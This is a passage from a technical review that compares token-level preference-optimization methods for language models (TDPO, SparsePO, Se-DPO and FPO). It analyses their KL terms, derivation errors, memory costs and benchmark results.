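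TDPO avoids the computation that sampling requires, and its full-vocabulary KL can detect part of the failure that Song and colleagues describe. If the policy shifts toward a response outside the dataset, its next-token distribution must change where that response branches off from a recorded one, and the KL at that position measures the change. TDPO does not measure what the policy does after the branch.

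### Divergence in early tokens

Many of the important branches come early in an answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 model trained by repeated rounds of DPO with the fine-tuned model it started from. They estimated the reverse KL at each token of generated answers to 1,000 instructions. It was high for the first tokens and fell substantially as the answers went on. A plausible reason for the drop is that the opening of an answer settles much of its content and tone, after which both models continue it in similar ways. The study covered only this pair of models.

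In preference data, the useful signal also seems to be concentrated early in the response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, keeping only the first half of each response gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.2%, compared with 24.9% for full responses. Keeping only the first quarter reduced it to 21.1%, slightly below the model's 21.5% before DPO. Reward models trained on human-written responses also did about as well with the first half as with the whole text, so the pattern is not just a product of machine-written data. It reflects where the responses differ, rather than which KL the training objective uses.

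TDPO1 is weak at limiting early divergence. Both responses follow the same prompt, so their sequential KLs contain identical terms at the first position and at every later position until their tokens differ. These terms cancel in the KL difference, so TDPO1 adds no restraint at the first token, however far the policy moves there.

In TDPO2, the KL values on the shared opening also cancel, but a gradient remains because the stop-gradient blocks only the gradient from the chosen response's copy. The rejected response's copy therefore acts as an ordinary forward KL penalty on the opening. This could be one reason TDPO2 did better than TDPO1, although Zeng and colleagues' experiments do not isolate its effect.

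### Forward KL in the objective

The most direct way to test KL direction is to change it in the RLHF objective, as Wang and colleagues' f-DPO does. Let ρ(y) be the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. DPO's implicit reward is β log ρ(y). With a forward KL penalty it becomes −β/ρ(y), plus a constant that cancels between the two responses, so the margin is

u_F = β/ρ(y_l) − β/ρ(y_w).

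Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability has not changed. To reach a margin of 3, forward-KL f-DPO has to make the rejected response 31 times less probable (a log-ratio of −3.4), while DPO needs a log-ratio of −30. So the direction of KL in the objective can strongly affect how far rejected responses drift, which gives Zeng and colleagues' suspicion some support.

Forward KL does not make training more balanced. Raising the chosen response's probability adds at most β, or 0.1, to the margin u_F, so nearly all of the margin must come from lowering the rejected response's probability. TDPO does not use this margin, since it keeps DPO's log-ratios.

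In Zeng and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the forward KL version of f-DPO had higher entropy than DPO but lower accuracy. This appears to support TDPO's premise about diversity. However, f-DPO can reduce its loss with a much smaller change in the rejected response's probability, so its policy may have stayed closer to the reference model at the same β.

### Does forward KL protect diversity?

The terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from a different kind of problem, in which a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one. The standard example is fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both.

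GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that regularized training does not fit well with the usual intuition that the direction of KL simply makes a policy seek or cover peaks. A language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, and its training target combines the reference model with the reward. They argue that the direction of KL changes the shape of that target.

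With reverse KL, the target is the one from the DPO derivation, proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). With forward KL, it is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Both formulas multiply the reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. If two answers are equally good and the reference model prefers one of them 9 to 1, the best policy also prefers it 9 to 1, whichever KL the objective uses. Forward KL does nothing to even them out.

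When rewards differ, both the direction and β matter. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.37 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.834 | 0.127 | 0.039 | 0.936 | 0.54 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.2 | 0.726 | 0.267 | 0.007 | 0.940 | 0.62 |

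At β = 0.1, forward KL gives higher entropy than reverse KL, but most of the extra probability goes to C, the worthless answer. Reverse KL at β = 0.2 gives higher entropy and a slightly higher expected reward than forward KL at β = 0.1. The example favors reverse KL because the reference model is nearly uniform, and minimizing reverse KL to a uniform distribution is the same as maximizing entropy. A different reference model could change the ranking, but this example shows that forward KL doesn't automatically give a better trade-off.

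In the 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that both KL directions tend to produce concentrated targets in common settings, such as weak regularization or several correct answers with equal rewards. Their method, MARA, changes the objective so that the target has several peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, attributing the loss of diversity to maximizing average reward, which KL regularization only counteracts. Its method divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards even without a KL term.

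These results concern reinforcement learning, but they also apply to DPO's target because DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. TDPO1's target has no advantage in diversity either, at least in the earlier two-token example. The reference model there is uniform, so policies with the same reverse KL also have the same entropy. At the same KL, DPO's target had a higher expected reward than TDPO1's.

### Whether TDPO can work for other reasons

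A defender of TDPO can accept all of this and still argue that the KL term may help. If squeezing causes the drift, a useful correction would return probability to the tokens that should not have lost it, and TDPO2 does this to some extent.

Suppose the reference model gave the four tokens in the squeezing example probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). When D is the rejected token, one DPO step raises A from 0.70 to 0.803 and lowers B from 0.20 to 0.139. With α = 0.5, TDPO2 raises A to only 0.779 and lowers B to 0.157, which reduces A's unwarranted gain by nearly a quarter. HyPO's results also suggest that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO can improve answers as well as reduce divergence.

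However, this defense also works with reverse KL. Replacing the forward KL on the rejected response with a reverse KL of the same weight raises A to 0.782 in this example, almost the same result. The direction matters more when the policy assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference model. Training TDPO2 with each direction of KL and comparing the models at equal total divergence could show how often that happens in practice.

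## Experiments that vary the KL strength from token to token

TDPO uses the same β at every position, so divergence on a comma counts as much as divergence on the word that makes a film review positive. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) argue that only a few tokens decide a preference. They expect responses to be more varied if only those tokens have to stay close to the reference model. Their method multiplies each token's log-ratio and KL term by a weight called a mask. It builds on TDPO's derivation, and the experiments include both TDPO losses as baselines. Jun Wang worked on both papers, so the comparison is not fully independent.

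### The masked derivation

SparsePO starts from TDPO's per-token objective and multiplies the KL penalty by a mask m(s) between 0 and 1:

E[A_ref(s, z)] − β m(s) KL(π_θ(·|s) || π_ref(·|s)).

A mask of 0.5 halves β in that state. Solving for Q_ref as in TDPO gives

Q_ref(s, z) = β m(s) log(π_m(z|s) / π_ref(z|s)) + β m(s) log Z(s),

where π_m is the policy that maximizes the masked objective. Subtracting V_ref cancels the log Z(s) terms, as in TDPO, provided that the mask depends only on the tokens already written. With E_ref for the average over the reference model's tokens, what remains is

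A_ref(s, y^t) = β m(s) [log(π_m(y^t|s) / π_ref(y^t|s)) − E_ref log(π_m(z|s) / π_ref(z|s))].

The algebra is correct up to this point. The expectation equals −KL(π_ref || π_m), so subtracting it adds a forward KL, as in TDPO. But the appendix of the October 2024 version mistakenly replaces the whole term, including its minus sign, with −KL(π_m || π_ref), which changes both the direction of the KL and its sign. V_ref averages over the reference model's tokens, and the replacement would be correct if it averaged over the policy's tokens instead.

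The earlier two-token example shows the effect. When the mask is 1 and the first token is `a`, the reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each possible second token, while the target policy assigns 0.88 to `a`.

| Second token | True advantage | Log-ratio | Log-ratio plus forward KL | Log-ratio minus reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | 0.566 | 1.000 | 0.238 |
| b | −1 | −1.434 | −1.000 | −1.762 |
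| Average under the reference model | 0 | −0.434 | 0 | −0.762 |

The printed formula (last column) doesn't recover the advantages, and its values don't average to zero. It predicts that people will prefer aa to ba 56% of the time, but the true figure in this example is 73%.

Write D_m for the sequential KL with each position multiplied by its mask, and u_m for the DPO margin with its log-ratios masked in the same way. The printed loss is then

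L = −E[log σ(u_m − β D_m(x, y_w; π_θ || π_ref) + β D_m(x, y_l; π_θ || π_ref))].

Minimizing the printed loss penalizes divergence on the chosen response and rewards it on the rejected one, which is the opposite of what TDPO1 does. The penalty on the chosen response might be useful, since TDPO2 also avoids rewarding divergence there. The reward on the rejected response would add to the drift that TDPO was designed to reduce. In the earlier three-token example, where B is the rejected token, DPO moves the logits of A, B and C in the direction (0.85, −0.95, 0.10). TDPO1 weakens this update to (0.60, −0.70, 0.10), while the printed loss with a mask of 1 strengthens it to (0.97, −1.05, 0.08).

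### Whether a mask of 1 recovers TDPO

When both masks equal 1, the SparsePO loss as printed is not equivalent to TDPO, although Christopoulou and colleagues say it is. Correcting the algebra would make it equivalent to TDPO1, but not to TDPO2, which has an α and a stop-gradient that SparsePO lacks.

In January 2025, Tutunov and colleagues, who include SparsePO's co-author Haitham Bou-Ammar, restated the SparsePO loss in a corrected form that uses a forward KL and subtracts the chosen response's KL from the rejected response's. Setting the masks to 1 in that version gives TDPO1's margin exactly. But in their restatement of TIS-DPO, a method that weights tokens by their estimated importance, the KL has the same direction and sign as in SparsePO's appendix. A reader who implements a "TDPO-style" KL term from one of these papers could therefore get either sign.

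The two formulas for SparsePO would train different models, and it is unclear from the reported results which one was used. On film reviews, the learned masks led to higher divergence than any baseline. A loss that rewards divergence on rejected responses could cause this, but so could a correct loss whose masks remove the KL constraint from many tokens. Christopoulou and colleagues promised to release their code on acceptance, and the first thing to check there is the sign of the KL term.

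### Two kinds of mask

The first version, MaPO, takes its mask from the reference model's internal activations. At each token, it averages the output of each feed-forward, residual and attention component. It then standardizes these averages across the response and averages them over all the components. The resulting mask multiplies both the log-ratio and the KL term.

This definition does not meet the derivation's conditions. Standardized values average zero over a response, and the definition does not rescale them, so some tokens must get a negative mask, which would reverse their training signal. Standardizing also makes each token's mask depend on later tokens, while the derivation requires it to depend only on earlier ones.

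The second version, also called SparsePO, learns the mask during training. For each layer of the reference model, it takes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's hidden vector and applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. It then combines the results from all layers with another weighted sum and ReLU. A token with a mask of zero drops out of the loss. The log-ratio and the KL can share one mask or have separate ones, m_u and m_d.

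Only the shared mask follows from the derivation, which multiplies both terms by a single factor, m(s). With separate masks and the correct KL, a token's average score under the reference model is (m_d − m_u) times the forward KL, but an advantage must average zero.

Training the mask on the preference loss also creates a shortcut. Suppose two tokens in a chosen response have log-ratios of +3 and −1. With masks of 1, they add 2β to the margin. Lowering the second mask to zero raises this to 3β, which reduces the loss without changing the policy. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate mask networks for chosen and rejected responses but abandoned them because they overfitted, as one would expect if training reduced the loss by adjusting the masks instead of the policy. The final method uses one network for both responses and regularizes its weights, which makes the shortcut harder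 to exploit but does not remove it.

### Film reviews with β varied

Christopoulou and colleagues repeated the IMDb experiment with GPT-2 Large. They built preference pairs by sampling two continuations of each review opening and using a sentiment classifier to pick the better one. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they trained every method at many values of β, from 0.01 to 20, so DPO's frontier no longer depends on a single setting. Every 100 steps, they sampled one response per test prompt and measured its reward and divergence from the reference model.

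TDPO2 allowed slightly more divergence than TDPO1 without reaching higher rewards. This contradicts the original experiment, in which TDPO2 had the better frontier and tighter control. One difference is that Christopoulou and colleagues used α = 0.7, which they attribute to Zeng and colleagues, whose stated default is 0.5. So small a change seems unlikely to reverse the order. TDPO1 did better. It reached about the same rewards as MaPO, which had the best frontier at moderate divergence and reached higher rewards than DPO. These results give some support to the claim that TDPO's KL terms can help on this task, but not to the further changes in TDPO2.

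The learned masks covered a much wider range of divergence than any baseline. SparsePO matched MaPO's rewards with separate masks and fell slightly short with a shared mask.

The masks also changed during training in a way that fits poorly with the premise that few tokens matter. About 80% of the values in the mask on the log-ratios were zero at the start, but in some runs this share fell to 20%. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the mask first selects the most informative tokens and then adds others. But in those runs it ended up including most tokens, even though a handful of words should be enough to determine the sentiment in this task.

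### Dialogue training and general benchmarks

In the next experiment, Christopoulou and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B on the Anthropic dialogue data and scored the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard 2, a collection of tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. The table gives the average of the leaderboard's seven scores, along with two scores from IFEval and one from MuSR. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. Its two scores are the share of individual instructions followed and the share of prompts with every instruction followed. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning.

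| Method | Average | IFEval, instructions | IFEval, prompts | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 7.22 | 25.90 | 14.97 | 4.02 |
| DPO | 5.74 | 21.46 | 10.54 | 3.77 |
| TDPO1 | 5.71 | 20.62 | 9.98 | 4.30 |
| TDPO2 | 5.32 | 18.47 | 8.32 | 5.87 |
| MaPO | 6.45 | 22.78 | 12.57 | 3.94 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 6.65 | 22.78 | 12.38 | 6.67 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 6.25 | 22.78 | 11.28 | 3.45 |

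Every method did worse than the starting model. TDPO2 had the lowest average of all the methods tested, including SimPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that penalizes falls in the chosen response's probability. TDPO2 lost 1.90 points, while DPO lost 1.48, although one would expect TDPO2 to preserve the starting model's abilities best if it restrains divergence best.

These results are weaker evidence against TDPO2 than the ranking suggests. TDPO2 scored below DPO overall only because of IFEval, which accounts for two of the seven scores, and it beat DPO by 2.1 points on MuSR. Many of the scores are close to the floor, and every model scored below 1 out of 100 in mathematics. The benchmarks also don't measure how helpful, harmless or varied the models' answers were, which is what the training data and the KL terms should affect.

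A smaller study with Pythia 410M and a different preference dataset compared the learned mask with a mask of random numbers between 0 and 1. The random mask averaged 7.51. The learned mask averaged between 7.46 and 8.14 when only the strength of its regularization changed, so a badly tuned learned mask did no better than a random one. A binary mask, which either keeps a token or drops it, averaged 7.01. The study included no DPO or TDPO model, so we can't tell how much any of the masks helped.

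### Summaries

Of the four experiments, the one on summaries comes closest to testing the trade-off between quality and diversity. Christopoulou and colleagues trained the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled five summaries for each of 120 posts at four temperatures. They measured diversity with self-BLEU and relevance with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compare a summary's wording and meaning, respectively, with those of a human-written one.

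SparsePO with a shared mask scored higher on relevance than DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 at comparable self-BLEU, but it did worse on EDNA, a measure that combines faithfulness to the post with diversity of meaning. The gaps narrowed as the temperature rose, and all the methods were about equal at 1.0. Christopoulou and colleagues report no advantage for either TDPO version over DPO.

The baselines and MaPO used β = 0.5, but SparsePO used β = 0.1, so SparsePO's lead in relevance may partly come from the weaker KL penalty.

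### Code

For the last task, Christopoulou and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B to write Python programs. The training problems came from MBPP, which is separate from the HumanEval benchmark. In each training pair, the chosen program passed its tests and the rejected one failed. They sampled 100 solutions per test problem.

| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
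|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.22 | 38.41 | 17.83 | 59.60 |
| DPO | 14.61 | 46.34 | 21.36 | 62.40 |
| TDPO1 | 14.46 | 46.34 | 21.58 | 61.60 |
| TDPO2 | 13.30 | 45.73 | 19.93 | 62.00 |
| MaPO | 14.12 | 42.07 | 20.93 | 62.20 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 14.15 | 42.68 | 20.92 | 64.80 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 14.39 | 44.51 | 19.81 | 62.00 |

A model that gives up some accuracy for diversity should have a lower pass@1 and a higher pass@100. TDPO2 has a lower pass@1 than DPO on both benchmarks but no gain in pass@100. The pass@100 differences are only one problem on HumanEval and two on MBPP, so TDPO2 solved about as many problems as DPO, but less reliably. TDPO1 scores almost the same as DPO throughout.

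SparsePO scored 64.80 on MBPP, solving 12 more of the 500 problems than DPO did. Christopoulou and colleagues take this as a possible sign of more diverse generation. On HumanEval, the same model solved six fewer of the 164 problems than DPO did. The comparison is fair in one respect, because they tuned β for each method. But they tuned it on HumanEval itself, so the HumanEval scores are probably a little too high for every method.

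Christopoulou and colleagues conclude from results for DPO, TDPO and their variants that restricting divergence keeps a model close to its original domain but "does not guarantee better ground-truth rewards or better downstream task performance". They add that plain restriction can even hurt when a preference is complex, as with helpfulness or working code. Their results for TDPO2 support the first claim well. The claim that restriction can hurt is less certain, because they do not report each finished model's divergence alongside its scores, so TDPO2 may have done worse for some other reason.

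The version published in November 2025, *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025), makes somewhat different claims in its abstract. It reports win-rate gains of 10 percentage points on summaries and 3 on dialogue. It also reports that the method does not compromise reasoning, whereas the 2024 abstract claimed an improvement of up to 2 points. Code generation is no longer listed among the successful tasks.

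### Se-DPO

SparsePO's mask always multiplies β, so choosing a mask amounts to choosing a separate β for each position. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, released in August 2026, start from such a position-specific β_t but end up with a loss that has no KL terms:

L_Se-DPO = −E[log σ(Σ_t c_t β ℓ_t(y_w) − Σ_t c_t β ℓ_t(y_l))], with c_t = β/β_t,

where ℓ_t is the log-ratio of the token at position t. They call c_t the token's credit. If every credit is 1, this is the DPO loss.

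The derivation gives each token a reward R and finds the next-token distribution that maximizes the expected reward minus β_t times the reverse KL. Solving for the reward gives

R(s_t, y^t) = β_t ℓ_t + β_t log Z_t.

The margin should therefore also contain the sum of β_t log Z_t over the chosen response minus the same sum over the rejected one, but Se-DPO leaves out both sums. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these terms don't generally cancel, because the two responses' tokens have different contexts. They call the loss a "principled approximation" and argue that the error cannot grow through a uniform increase in the credits, because they normalize the credits to average 1 in each response.

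The error can still be large. In the two-token example, with β_t = 1 everywhere and each response's reward assigned to its last token, the log-ratios of aa and ba differ by 0.566 and the omitted terms differ by 1.434 − 1 = 0.434. The true difference in reward is 1, so the approximation misses 43% of it. TDPO1's KL difference has the same size here, 0.434, because TDPO1 keeps the information that Se-DPO drops.

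The omitted terms arise because Zhao and colleagues solve for each position separately, ignoring later rewards. The soft values from *From r to Q* include those rewards, and using them leaves no partition functions in the margin. This holds even when β_t varies, as long as it depends only on the context. A loss built from weighted log-ratios can therefore be exact, but only if its weights are β_t/β.

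Se-DPO weights each token's log-ratio by β/β_t, the inverse of the weight in the equation for R. If β = 0.1 and β_t = 0.05, the token gets half its DPO weight in the equation for R and twice its DPO weight in Se-DPO. Zhao and colleagues interpret a high credit as permission to move further from the reference model, but in their equation a large weight on the log-ratio goes with a stronger KL penalty. SparsePO's mask has the correct orientation. It is safer to think of Se-DPO as DPO with weighted tokens than as a method for distributing a KL budget.

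The credits come from a separate argument about noise. If each token's implicit reward is a noisy estimate of a true reward, the margin is least noisy when each token's credit is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Zhao and colleagues estimate the size of the true reward from the size of the current implicit reward, and the variance from the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. A small network turns the two numbers into a credit. The network keeps learning throughout training because the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change. In a DPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top tokens early and late in training overlapped by only 56%.

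The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 pairs of its own responses, ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against versions of GPT-4, and MT-Bench scores responses out of 10. The static version fixes the credits after a short warmup, and TGDPO uses token-level guidance from a previously trained model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score |
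|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Static credits | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO beat DPO by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.1 on Arena-Hard. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was still higher, at 47.4% to DPO's 38.2%. But on MT-Bench, it scored a full point below the model it started from. When trained on pairs ranked by another reward model, PairRM, it scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, averaging above 9 for writing and the humanities but below 5 for reasoning, coding and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also trained two smaller models, using low-rank adapters instead of updating all the weights. On these models, Se-DPO still beat DPO on both win rates, but TGDPO matched or beat Se-DPO on some tests.

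Zhao and colleagues did not compare Se-DPO with TDPO or SparsePO. Se-DPO's loss has no KL term, so its higher win rates must come from how it weights the log-ratios. SparsePO's gains over TDPO may also come from how it weights the log-ratios, since every version of SparsePO masks them as well as the KL terms.

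## The cost of full-vocabulary KL and cheaper substitutes

DPO uses one log-probability per token from each model, while TDPO uses both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position of both responses. Google's Gemma models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so for a response of 1,024 tokens each model produces 1,024 × 256,000 ≈ 262 million values. As Yin and colleagues point out, that is nearly a tenth of the number of parameters in Gemma-2-2B. With two responses and two models, the total is about 1.05 billion values per preference pair, or 4.2 GB at 32 bits each.

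Zeng and colleagues' PyTorch listing needs more memory than this. From the two models' logits, it creates five more arrays of the same shape: the policy's log-probabilities, the reference model's probabilities and log-probabilities, the differences between the log-probabilities, and the products that are summed to get the KL. If all seven arrays are in memory at once, one pair takes nearly 15 GB. The extra arithmetic is minor by comparison, because computing each logit already takes thousands of multiplications and the KL adds only a few operations per logit.

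### Computing the KL in blocks

DPO's memory advantage is smaller in practice than its formula suggests. A token's log-probability includes the softmax normalizer, which sums over the whole vocabulary, so ordinary DPO code also builds the full array of logits. Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) measured this cost for standard next-token training in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*. The log-probabilities took up 40% of training memory for Phi 3.5 Mini, which has a vocabulary of 32,064 tokens, and 89% for Gemma-2-2B.

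*Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* describes a method that processes the vocabulary in small blocks, keeping only the correct token's logit and a running total for the normalizer. This reduced the memory for Gemma's loss computation from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing training. DPO can use the same method because it also needs only one log-probability per position.

The forward KL depends on every logit, but a program can still accumulate it in blocks. With z for the logits and Z for the softmax normalizers,

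KL(π_ref || π_θ) = Σ_v π_ref(v) (z_ref(v) − z_θ(v)) + log Z_θ − log Z_ref.

The program only has to keep three running totals: the weighted sum and the two normalizers. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes code of this kind for distillation, in which a student model is trained to match a teacher's next-token distributions. The code computes the exact full-vocabulary KL without storing any vocabulary-sized array. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) instead processes the response in chunks and recomputes the logits to compute the gradient. If the teacher is the reference model and the student is the policy, the forward KL in distillation is the same as TDPO's. The 15 GB therefore comes from a simple implementation, and TDPO could avoid it with some extra computation.

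### Caching the reference model's outputs

The reference model never changes, so DPO users can run it over the dataset once, store a single log-probability per response, and keep the model out of memory during training. Doing the same for TDPO would mean storing the full distribution over the vocabulary at every token position. At 16 bits per value, a 1,024-token response takes 524 MB with Gemma's vocabulary, and 60,000 pairs of such responses take 63 terabytes. Distillation researchers have run into the same problem. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a figure of 200 kB per position for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) calls storing full logits prohibitive even on disk.

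DeepSeek's solution is to store the teacher's last hidden vector at each position. A language model multiplies this vector by a fixed output matrix to compute its logits, so the vector and the matrix are enough to recover all of them. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, calculate that the vector takes 8,192 bytes per position for Qwen3-8B, compared with 303,872 for the full logits. In a 200-step training run, the loss from the stored vectors matched the loss from a live teacher exactly at every step. For the 60,000 pairs above, the cache for a Qwen3-8B reference model would shrink from 37 terabytes to one. Training would still need the reference model's output matrix, which has about 622 million entries, but not the rest of its eight billion parameters.

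A more common approach in distillation is to store only the teacher's most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. The loss then doesn't measure how much probability moves between the stored tokens and the others. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with twelve tokens, four of them stored, in which the policy triples the total probability of the other eight from 0.20 to 0.60. The full KL is 0.335 nats, but the truncated KL is still zero. Treating the eight missing tokens as one extra token would fix this case. In their experiments with Llama models, the teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside the top 256. A student trained on the truncated KL alone gave them 7.8%, and one trained on the full KL gave them 4.7%.

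Truncating the KL may have little effect on what a model can do. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from an eight-billion-parameter one with only 15 stored tokens per position. This student scored no worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than one trained on the whole vocabulary, although its full-vocabulary KL got worse during training. But TDPO uses the KL to preserve diversity, and part of a model's diversity lies in its less likely tokens. A truncated KL would not change if the policy moved probability from all of those tokens to the stored ones proportionally.

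Random sampling also saves space. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi et al., 2025) proves that storing only the top tokens gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution. Its method instead draws tokens at random from that distribution, and storing 64 draws takes 192 bytes per position. In distillation, the sampled gradient is correct on average. That guarantee does not carry over to TDPO, which passes the KL through a sigmoid. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, its average over sampled KL estimates generally differs from its value at the exact KL. *TokenRatio* also estimates the KL, treating the exact calculation as too demanding.

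### FPO: comparing features instead of probabilities

Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), which Yin and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder to compare the two models' internal activations instead of their distributions over the vocabulary. This is a small network that converts a model's hidden vector into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero at any one position. Researchers train it to reconstruct the hidden vector from the few active features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts.

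The autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 features, of which fewer than 50 are strongly active at a time. FPO averages each feature's activation over the whole response, once for the policy and once for the reference model. It then selects the strongest features in either model and takes the mean squared difference:

D_FPO(x, y) = (1/k) Σ_i (c_θ,i − c_ref,i)²,

where c_θ,i and c_ref,i are the averaged activations of feature i and the sum covers the selected features. This number replaces the sequential KL in TDPO2's KL difference. FPO keeps TDPO2's stop-gradient and its α of 0.5.

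Storing the averages for all 16,000 features takes only 32 kB per response at 16 bits each, compared with 524 MB for the full distributions. Yin and colleagues propose storing just the k strongest. The policy's strongest features change during training, so a few may not be among those stored.

Averaging over the response also discards information. Suppose a feature has activations 2 and 0 at the two positions of a response under the reference model. If the policy reverses these values, the averages are the same and D_FPO is zero, although the models' predictions may differ at both positions. A theorem in the paper shows that the squared feature difference bounds the forward KL if the autoencoder is accurate and the logits have changed little. But the theorem applies to a single position, not to the averaged quantity in the loss.

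FPO also divides each response's log-ratio in the DPO margin by the response's length, as SimPO does with log-probabilities. Comparing FPO with TDPO2 therefore tests both changes together.

### Memory use and win rates

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on example conversations, then trained them for one epoch on UltraFeedback with each method. They chose Gemma because pretrained sparse autoencoders were available for all its layers. For other models, someone would first have to train one. Jun Wang worked on both TDPO and FPO, so these comparisons are not fully independent of TDPO's creators.

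With the 2B model, FPO used about 17% less memory than TDPO2 and nearly the same amount as SimPO, which has no reference model. The 17% figure overstates how much memory the KL terms use, because part of the saving comes from removing the reference model from memory, which DPO can also do. The paper reports no training times, so only the memory measurements support its claim that FPO needs far fewer computational resources.

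Yin and colleagues also measured the sequential KL on chosen and rejected responses, and described FPO's control of it as excellent. On 32 sets of responses, the KL gap between chosen and rejected responses fell as the feature gap fell. This suggests that FPO's less computationally demanding measure can restore some of the balance that TDPO aims for, even though averaging could in principle hide large differences.

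GPT-4 Turbo compared the quality of FPO's answers with those of each other method. The table shows FPO's win rates in percent. Length-controlled (LC) win rates correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Opponent | 2B: AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | 2B: AlpacaEval 2 | 2B: Arena-Hard | 9B: AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | 9B: AlpacaEval 2 | 9B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.1 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
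| DPO | 51.7 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| TDPO1 | 51.5 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| TDPO2 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 |
| SimPO | 51.1 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 51.0 |

The abstract reports an improvement of more than 5 points over state-of-the-art baselines, but FPO leads by that much only against the SFT model, which had no preference training. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and most of FPO's leads over the other preference-trained models are smaller than that. Its largest leads over those models, against TDPO1 and TDPO2 with the 2B model, mostly disappear after length control, which suggests that FPO's answers were longer. On the 9B model, FPO and TDPO2 are level.

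Another experiment on the 2B model adds a KL term to SimPO, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the constraint. The win rates seem to be against TDPO2, since its own entry is exactly 50%. With length control, SimPO scored 49.8%, SimPO with KL 50.6%, and FPO 50.2%. So adding the KL term made little difference, nor did replacing it with features. Without length control, FPO's win rate was 51.8%. If the opponent was TDPO2, that is 2.2 points below the figure in the main table, so differences of this size probably don't mean much.

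Stronger constraints lowered FPO's accuracy. This happened with a larger α, which held the policy closer to the reference model, and with autoencoders at additional layers. Accuracy fell from 64.1% with layer 25 alone to 58.2% with layers 24 and 25, and to 51.4% with three layers. Yin and colleagues found the stop-gradient useful in FPO, as Zeng and colleagues did in TDPO2.

Unlike a KL over the vocabulary, FPO can constrain a chosen kind of behavior. When Yin and colleagues constrained features associated with French, French output fell from 80% to 3%, while German and Italian were less affected. This selectivity can also do harm, as constraining safety-related features raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 30% to 80%.

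### A much smaller gap in entropy

The paper also repeats the comparison of accuracy and diversity from the original TDPO experiments, measuring accuracy on UltraFeedback and entropy on AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9 | 1.66 |
| TDPO1 | 63.2 | 1.65 |
| TDPO2 | 64.2 | 1.68 |
| SimPO | 63.4 | 1.64 |
| SimPO with KL | 63.6 | 1.66 |
| FPO | 64.1 | 1.68 |

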